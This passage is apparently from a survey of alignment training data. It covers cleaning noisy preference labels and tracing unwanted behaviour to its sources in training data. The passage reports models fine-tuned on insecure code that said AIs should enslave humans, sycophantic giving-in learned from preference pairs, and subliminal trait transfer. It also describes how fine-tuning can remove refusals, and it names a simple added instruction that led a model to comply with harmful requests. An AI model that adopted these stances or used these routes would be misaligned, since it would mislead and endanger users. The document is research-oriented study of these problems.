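The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57%. Later work has been more cautious. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such studies show that superficial methods work to some degree, which leaves open how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that supporters rely on three separate kinds of evidence, which show that a model can be adapted with a few examples, with changes to a few of its parameters, or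 with a well-designed prompt. These don't obviously test the same claim, and critics have exploited the vagueness of terms such as "knowledge". If alignment were mostly style, that would help explain why jailbreak prompts undo it so easily, but it would also be a reason to doubt that a thousand good examples can make a model safe.

Developers have not kept their fine-tuning datasets as small as *LIMA*'s, and the Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million examples. Most research on cleaning now focuses on preference pairs, where a wrong label trains the model towards the worse reply.

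### Dropping pairs that a reward model disputes

The simplest filter scores both replies in each pair with a reward model that was not used to produce the labels, and drops any pair whose preferred reply gets the lower score. A margin filter is stricter and keeps a pair only if $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one point, it keeps only pairs where the reward model predicts that at least 73% of people would agree with the label.

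Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public DPO datasets this way in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model's rankings matched only 70–80% of the labels. The match was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

Not all of the disputed labels are mistakes. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 often gave both replies the same score, and people agree with the labels only 59–68% of the time. On pairs that close, the reward model's ranking may be no more accurate than the label. Still, when Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on each dataset with and without the disputed pairs, removing the pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

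Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept prompts that an AI judge had rated good or excellent, but left out very easy ones and the disputed pairs. Within each dataset they also removed duplicates and pairs whose preferred reply scored in the bottom quarter (the bottom 80% for Code-Preference-Pairs, so that code would not dominate). Models trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better on average than those trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but worse on code and instruction following. The team therefore put back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 pairs with information-seeking or reasoning prompts of only average quality. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

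| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without disputed pairs | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Mix of five, reward filter only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Mix of five, prompt-quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| UltraMix (all steps) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models. The middle rows are harder to interpret because dropping disputed pairs improved each dataset on its own, yet a mixture built with the reward filter alone did worse than unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 22.7% to 13.8%, which suggests that the mixture had lost something the model needed for mathematics. A filter changes both the tasks a dataset covers and the accuracy of its labels, and an average over benchmarks cannot separate the two effects.

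There is also reason for caution about why the last step worked. Djuhera and colleagues credit the 3,000 extra pairs with gains across all benchmarks and report that the share of information-seeking prompts rose from 33.4% to 38.7%. Adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 could raise that share only to 34.5%, even if all of them were information-seeking.

Another drawback of margin filters is that they would probably discard pairs where the preference is a matter of taste, such as the two San Diego replies, because a reward model is likely to score both replies similarly. Benchmarks of this sort would not detect that loss.

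### Dropping difficult pairs and careless users

Another kind of filter removes pairs that the model in training keeps ranking against their labels. Such a label may be wrong, or it may be right for a reason the model cannot yet pick up. DPO gives these pairs extra weight, so removing them limits the damage in both cases. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) cite work by Gao and colleagues (2025) on the risks of difficult examples, but object that discarding suspicious pairs wastes those whose labels could simply be reversed. Filtering can also remove difficult pairs that are useful for alignment, such as a polished false answer next to a clumsy true one. A model that never trains on such pairs has less chance to learn that accuracy matters more than polish.

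Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, filter people instead of pairs. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read carefully and some will click at random. Cai and Li's idea is to have two models of unequal strength write the replies. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while careless users will pick each about half the time. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability $\mu$, and user $j$ pays attention a fraction $\eta_j$ of the time, then

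$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a user who pays attention 98% of the time picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while one who pays attention 20% of the time picks it in about 27. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The developer then drops the users with the lowest estimated attentiveness.

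Cai and Li tested filtering out careless users in a simulation where 400 users each labelled 50 pairs of replies. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the model before training by one to six percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. A stricter filter worked best when more of the users were careless. When the same model wrote both replies, the filter could not identify the careless users, and the win rate stayed at 59%. Knowing exactly which users were careless would have raised it to 67%.

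The formula also shows that the filter can mistake unusual preferences for inattention. A fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model's replies 60% of the time produces the same clicks as someone who pays attention 20% of the time but always prefers the stronger model when they do. Cai and Li separate the two by assuming that all attentive users favour the stronger model equally often. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter replies will therefore look careless, and the filter will remove their labels. The experiments could not reveal this problem because a single reward model made all the attentive choices, so no simulated user had unusual tastes.

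### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can also keep every pair and change the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that chance flips each label with probability $e$, where $e$ is below one half. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss when $w$ is the preferred reply and $L(l,w)$ for the loss when the label is reversed. The robust loss for a recorded label is

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

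It gives the recorded label a little more than full weight and subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. To see why, suppose that $w$ really is better. The dataset records the pair correctly with probability $1-e$ and in reverse with probability $e$, so the average robust loss is

$$(1-e)\,\hat L(w,l) + e\,\hat L(l,w) = \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]L(w,l) + \big[e(1-e) - e(1-e)\big]L(l,w)}{1-2e} = L(w,l)$$

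The terms in $L(l,w)$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$, which leaves the loss that clean labels would have given.

When 15% of labels are flipped ($e = 0.15$), the recorded label gets a weight of $0.85/0.7 \approx 1.21$ and the opposite label a weight of $-0.15/0.7 \approx -0.21$. Suppose the model currently gives the better reply a DPO margin of 1, so that $L(w,l)$ is about 0.31 and $L(l,w)$ about 1.31. The corrected loss is then 0.10 for a correct label and 1.53 for a flipped one. Its average over the 85% correct and 15% flipped labels is 0.31, exactly the loss with clean labels. The ordinary DPO loss would average 0.46 and train the model towards a smaller margin.

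This guarantee holds on average, but a training set usually has only one label for each pair. The correction therefore depends on errors cancelling out across similar pairs, which takes more data as $e$ grows. At $e = 0.45$ the weights are 5.5 and $-4.5$, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. The robust loss also has no lower limit. The ordinary DPO loss flattens once a margin is large, but the robust loss with $e = 0.15$ keeps falling by about 0.21 per point of margin, even on pairs whose labels are wrong. An alternative, cDPO, avoids this by using $(1-e)L(w,l) + eL(l,w)$, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any label but does not recover the clean loss.

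*Provably Robust DPO* reports that its loss withstood noisy labels better than ordinary DPO in experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF. But no loss of this kind repairs damage from an earlier training stage. In a film-review experiment in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), researchers put poor replies into the SFT data and left the preference pairs unchanged. The model's reward was still clearly lower after DPO.

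### Errors that are not random

Random errors are fairly harmless even without the robust loss. If 75% of annotators would, on reflection, prefer the shorter of two replies, and chance flips 15% of all labels, 67.5% of the labels still favour the shorter reply. The model learns the right order but with too small a margin, which the robust loss corrects.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, analyse the more general case where the error rate depends on the pair and on the direction of the mistake. If a share $p$ of annotators truly prefers reply A, the share of labels that favour A is

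$$q = (1-e_A)\,p + e_B\,(1-p)$$

where $e_A$ is the chance that a label which should favour A ends up favouring B, and $e_B$ is the chance of the opposite mistake. DPO learns a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ where clean labels would have taught it $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Now suppose the annotators are biased towards length. Those who should pick the shorter reply mistakenly pick the longer one 40% of the time, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Only $0.6 \times 75\% = 45\%$ of the labels favour the shorter reply, so the model learns the wrong order however much data it sees. The robust loss makes this worse because it replaces the observed share $q$ with $(q-e)/(1-2e)$, which turns 67.5% back into 75% when errors are random but turns 45% into 43% here. Setting $e$ to the true overall error rate of 30% lowers the figure to 37.5%. The correction assumes that the reply favoured by most labels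 is the right one, so it increases that reply's share even when the labels favour the wrong reply.

Qu and colleagues show that giving each label its own weight could cancel the distortion exactly, but finding the right weights would require clean labels. Instead, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and favour weights under which the model ranks the two replies the same way for both versions of the prompt. In tests with random noise, they report larger gains over other methods at medium and high noise rates. A model that had learned to prefer long replies would rank them first for both versions, so this check seems unlikely to expose a length bias.

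### Correcting labels during training

PLC-DPO drops the fixed error rate and decides pair by pair. Cho and colleagues treat every label as clean, flipped or tied, where a tie means that the pair gives no good reason to prefer either reply. The evidence comes from the DPO margin $m$, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the labelled winner. They subtract the running average of recent margins from $m$, divide by the running standard deviation and call the result $z$. A large positive $z$ counts as evidence for the label, a large negative $z$ as evidence against it, and a value near zero as weak evidence either way. The method converts $z$ into three weights that add up to one and trains on the mixture

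$$q_{\text{clean}}\,L(w,l) + q_{\text{flip}}\,L(l,w) + q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

where the last term is smallest when the model favours neither reply. Early in training the margins carry little information, so PLC-DPO begins as ordinary DPO. It phases in the corrections later, and applies them most strongly to pairs where one of the three weights clearly dominates.

With equal starting weights and the method's two temperature settings at 1, a pair at $z = 2$ gets a clean weight of 96%, and a pair at $z = -2$ gets a flip weight of 96%. Because $z$ measures a pair's margin relative to other pairs, the method can also reverse a label that matches the model's ranking. If the average margin has grown to 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a $z$ of $-1.5$ and gets a flip weight of 91%.

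When Cho and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels, the average flip weight was 0.47 for swapped pairs and 0.20 for the others. A randomly chosen swapped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen untouched one about 73% of the time. Flip weights are therefore useful for identifying wrong labels but far from reliable, and the method also reverses some correct labels.

The models nevertheless improved. Over 57 combinations of base model, training dataset and test, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on the same data. The next-best method, a baseline that Cho and colleagues call rDPO, won 55.5%. (They cite a paper on length bias for it, so it may not be the robust loss described above.) Most of the benefit seems to depend on the data containing wrong labels. On two comparatively clean datasets, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO, at 50.0% and 50.9%. After the researchers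 swapped 30% of the labels in each, it won 72.3% and 69.5%. ROPO, an earlier method that filters out suspicious pairs, came close with 69.3% and 68.7%, which weakens the argument that correcting labels is much better than discarding the pairs.

The tie state contributes less to PLC-DPO than the flip state does. Removing it lowered the win rate by 1.4 points on average, while removing the flip state lowered it by 7.4. The tie state also barely distinguished ties from clear preferences. In a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie weight was 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie and 0.08 for pairs where they all chose the same winner. Ties still matter when they are common. After Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 points to 18.5.

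PLC-DPO has no outside check on which labels are correct. If most annotators favour long replies, the model learns to favour them too, and labels that correctly prefer a short reply then look flipped. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors. Their experiments with swapped labels do not test this, because the swaps did not favour any particular kind of reply.

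### Does the gap within a pair matter more than its quality?

Filters and robust losses start from replies already collected. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a pipeline in which developers generate replies, evaluate them, and turn the evaluations into alignment training data. At the first step, developers can use a different strategy and choose who writes the replies so that one is reliably better than the other.

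*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) holds that preference training can succeed even when the preferred reply is weak, as long as the rejected one is weaker. The developers of Olmo 3 used the idea for their preference data. For example, if a model already makes few mistakes in long division, imitating a worked solution with one mistake would teach it that mistake. In DPO, the same solution can be useful as the preferred reply when the rejected one has four mistakes, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, and the preferred reply has fewer mistakes. The paper cites earlier work by Yao and colleagues, in which training on pairs of wrong answers, one closer to the truth than the other, improved models on knowledge puzzles and on writing biographies.

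If the hypothesis is right, some of the filtering above is misdirected, because UltraMix discards pairs whose preferred reply has a low score, even if the rejected reply is much worse. Djuhera and colleagues did not test that step separately, so their results don't show whether it helped. They report that HelpSteer, where most pairs contain replies of similar quality, improved the SFT models by less than half a point. That fits the hypothesis, although HelpSteer's small size might also explain it.

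Other evidence is less favourable. When Cho and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, whose replies come from much older models, every method eventually made the model worse, which they attribute to replies worse than the model's own. HH-RLHF also has unreliable labels, so in many pairs the rejected reply is better than the chosen one, and the hypothesis does not predict a benefit from those pairs. It is also unclear whether a wider gap is always better. Cai and Li cite research in which very weak rejected replies hindered DPO, but in their own tests, training only on the truly attentive users gave a win rate of 67% whether the two models that wrote the replies were far apart, fairly close or identical.

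For alignment, how the two replies in a pair differ matters at least as much as how much they differ. A stronger model's reply will usually be more accurate than a weaker model's, but it may also be longer and more confident, so training on the difference teaches all of these traits together. Training on the burglary pair from HH-RLHF teaches a model to help more competently with the crime.

### What the outcome measures capture

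Djuhera and colleagues' evaluation has the advantage of not using the reward model that selected the training data. Most of their benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a model can't raise its score just by writing responses that the reward model would rate highly. But the benchmarks mainly cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions. The closest to an alignment test is TruthfulQA, which uses questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 56.8% to 63.3% and Qwen's from 54.5% to 58.0%. None of the 14 benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or flatters its users.

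Win rates come closer to measuring what people want from an assistant, but in these studies people rarely do the judging. Cai and Li use a reward model to simulate attentive users and also report a reward score as an outcome. Cho and colleagues also use a reward model as their main judge, and they use the same one as an "independent" check on the flip weights. They find that pairs with high flip weights tend to be those where the reward model scores the rejected reply higher. If that reward model gives long replies higher scores, it will contradict labels that favour short ones and also award wins to a model that has learned to write at length.

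Cho and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 56.8% on a sample from AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.4% on the full test under the reward model. On Vicuna it was 61.3%, compared with 76.9%. PLC-DPO still beat DPO on both tests, but the size of its advantage depended considerably on the judge. Its lead over ROPO shrank to a quarter of a point on AlpacaEval 2, and its six-point lead on Vicuna rests on 80 prompts, too few to rule out chance.

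Of the seven test sets in that study, only HH-RLHF was designed partly around harmlessness. On its prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was 45.8% for the smallest of the three models that Cho and colleagues first trained on UltraFeedback, 50.1% for the middle one and 65.4% for the largest.

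## Can unwanted behaviour be traced to particular training data?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause unwanted behaviour in unrelated areas, although filtering usually relies on the assumption that a model learns roughly what each example contains. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported such a case in February 2025 and later in a journal article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply consisted of code with a security flaw and no comment about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice.

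On a selected set of such questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the user's requests to ask for code with vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its replies. If so, a filter that checks only the replies can't distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one, because both contain the same code.

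### Why does narrow training spread?

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into often interpretable features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

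Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character is one way to make insecure code more likely, but it also makes other harmful behaviour more likely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search shows where the features are active, but showing that those documents created the features would require repeating the pretraining without the documents.

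*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding the model's earlier safety training. That can't be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues got it from a model with no post-training.

Several teams have since reproduced emergent misalignment, but some related results look fragile. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned their model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported very quick realignment at first, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the aligned and misaligned replies. The effect largely disappeared once the lengths matched.

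Measurement is another weak point. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. A low rate is also poor evidence that the training data was malicious. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) measured rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences, similar to the 4.0% that another group reported for deliberately misaligned code.

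When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, before the behavioural tests detected any misalignment. A developer could use this increase as an early warning of a problem in a dataset, but would still have to find the responsible examples.

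### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out what an example taught a model is to remove it, train again and compare. With 6,000 examples, that means 6,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They ask how some measure of behaviour $\phi$, such as the loss on a chosen output, would change if one training example $z$ had slightly more weight:

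$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained model's weights. The gradient of the loss on $z$, on the right, gives the direction in which $z$ pushes the weights. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ turns the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The gradient of $\phi$ then converts this movement into a change in behaviour. If $\phi$ is the loss on a harmful answer, a negative influence means that extra weight on $z$ makes the answer more likely.

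To see what the Hessian does, suppose a model has two weights and both gradients equal 1 for each. The loss curves steeply along the first weight (curvature 10) and gently along the second (curvature 0.1). The first weight then contributes $-0.1$ to the influence and the second $-10$. The first contributes less because moving it would quickly make the model worse on the rest of the training data, so one example can't shift it far.

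A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. A common approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Researchers can also drop the Hessian and measure how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. Another way to reduce computation is to compute gradients only for a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes fine-tuning take less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank.

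The accuracy of the estimates is hard to judge. The 2023 study compared them with another approximation instead of with retrained models. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train neural networks that far (*Under the Influence*, 2026). Even the true effect of one example is difficult to measure. When *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a small network with one example removed at a time, random differences between training runs obscured the effect, and predictions had almost no correlation with the results of individual runs. The correlation became clear only when the results were averaged over many runs.

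Researchers therefore usually test predictions about groups of examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, takes 100 versions of the small model GPT-2, each trained on a different half of the data, and checks whether the summed influence scores rank the versions' losses correctly.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied a group test to emergent misalignment. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored each example's influence on misaligned answers. They then removed a fifth of the data and trained again, with 12 runs for each condition. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

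| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the harmfulness ratings miss, but a drop from 45% to 40% is disappointing for a developer hoping to repair the model. Paulo and colleagues also found that training on a random 5% of the examples (about 300) produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of them. Removing the worst examples therefore can't help much, because the remaining ones are enough to cause the problem.

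The scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on models from the Qwen and Llama families and found that the most influential examples differed. Scores from one model still helped to filter data for another, but less well than that model's own scores. Dropping the Hessian, by contrast, reduced accuracy very little.

### Persona vectors

Influence functions can also give a high rank to training data that shares a topic with an answer but did not cause the unwanted behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The training data that influence functions ranked highest for this answer involved legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched the answer's details but had little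 to do with its malice.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent the trait itself. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Researchers use it to produce replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the model's activations over each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $v$ in the space of activations. They can then score a training example with prompt $x$ and reply $y$ by its projection difference:

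$$\mathrm{PD}(x,y) = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

where $a$ denotes the activations and $y'$ is the reply that the model would have written before training. Suppose a training reply scores 3.0 along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own reply scores 2.9, training on the example should change little. If its own reply scores 0.5, the example pulls the model strongly towards flattery. A filter that reads only the training reply would treat both cases alike.

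Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference is a very rough approximation of an influence function, obtained by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how the weights affect the activations. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, excluding the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian. A simpler version of projection difference, which does not use the model's own reply, took 57 seconds.

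Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between a dataset's projections and the change in a model's traits after training on it. Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They took four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with the highest-scoring examples removed. An AI judge rated the resulting model less "evil". Projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembled the test questions. They became unreliable on a dataset of faulty solutions to maths problems, where the simplest version sometimes failed to find the bad examples at all. This is a serious weakness for tracing emergent misalignment, because the training data and the resulting harm often have no topic in common.

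The simplest version did best on ordinary human-written data. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5% of the data, as ranked by the persona vector, gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The harm was slight even without filtering, so the more useful finding may be that 95% of the data was unnecessary for that benchmark.

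### Subliminal learning

All of these methods look for examples recognisably connected to the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data where a person would find no such connection. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before.

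The effect can be large, but it depends heavily on how the student model is trained and tested. In one version of the experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. That result used a LoRA rank of 32, while a rank of 2 gave 1.0% and a rank of 512 gave 10.3%. When Nief and colleagues tested the rank 32 model without the standing instructions used in training, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

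Cloud and colleagues found that the trait mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that when both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any task moves its weights in roughly the direction that the teacher's moved. This does not happen when the starting weights differ. The results in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. After an Olmo student was trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, it named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. Students became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

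Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from zero. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data and architectures, and finds that LoRA isn't required, contrary to Nief and colleagues. In some models, much of the signal is in how often each number appears, which a reader would not notice but a statistical test could detect.

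Developers rarely train on number lists outside experiments, but they routinely train on text from other models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which hidden traits passed between model families through natural language. A sensible precaution is to record which model wrote each example and under what instructions, since the source of a trait may not be identifiable from the text alone.

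### Tracing behaviour in real training runs

Researchers can now trace some behaviours to their source in a full preference dataset with modest compute, if they have the training data and an intermediate checkpoint. This works when a particular subset of the data causes the behaviour, but not when the cause is spread across the whole dataset.

The best example of successful tracing is Xiao and Aranguri's study of OLMo 2 7B, which its developers trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. For each pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one. They did the same for replies to test prompts from before and after DPO, then grouped the prompts and pairs whose differences pointed the same way. One group revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. The model refused harmful requests but complied with about 7% of them if the user added a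 harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In the matching training pairs, the harmful reply was wrongly marked as preferred and the refusal as rejected.

To check whether the pairs ranked highest by activations caused the harmful replies, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the DPO training with the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, either removed or given reversed labels. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful replies to 2.9%, and reversing their labels cut it to 1.7%. Both results were better than those from a gradient method or from an LLM judge asked to find the responsible pairs. Ranking by activations cost $30, while the gradient method would have cost $320 and the judge about $500. Because each check required a full DPO run, they tested only this behaviour.

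Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same kind of ranking on Olmo 3 and had much less success. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no clear example of this behaviour. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of those did the assistant abandon a right answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs barely reduced how often the model gave in.

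Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the models that had written the replies. Half of the pairs followed the delta learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a reply. It favours anything that the larger model does more often, and the larger model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 choices of model pair, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's. A developer could therefore predict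 the problem by testing the two models before generating any data.

Tracing behaviour to training data is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small Qwen model to answer a nonsense word with another nonsense word, partly by giving extra reward to some replies that contained the second word. Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find the replies that had received this bonus. The methods picked the right replies more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The bonus had made rewards more varied in some steps, which made the updates larger, so the methods were identifying the steps in which the model learned the most. Within those steps, none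 of the methods did noticeably better than chance at finding the replies responsible.

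## Can the choice of pretraining data make a model safer?

Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages, and what a model learns from it can persist through them. Researchers who change this data for safety have three aims. Some want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for biological weapons, out of the model. Others want to remove toxic text so that the model won't imitate it. More recently, some have tried to change the model's predictions of how an AI behaves by changing how the data portrays AI systems. A method that works for one aim may not work for another. For example, filtering can work well for removing dangerous knowledge but backfire when used to reduce toxicity.

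### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers mostly rely on post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests. This is a weak safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. It used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover biology that relates to biological weapons but is harmless in itself.

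Their filter has two stages to save compute. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted topics. More than 91% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then uses context to determine whether each remaining document is about the unwanted topics. An article about hospital hygiene might mention pathogens several times and still pass. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

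O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter dropped every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% in midtraining. A milder filter used the classifier in midtraining and dropped only 5% of the documents there.

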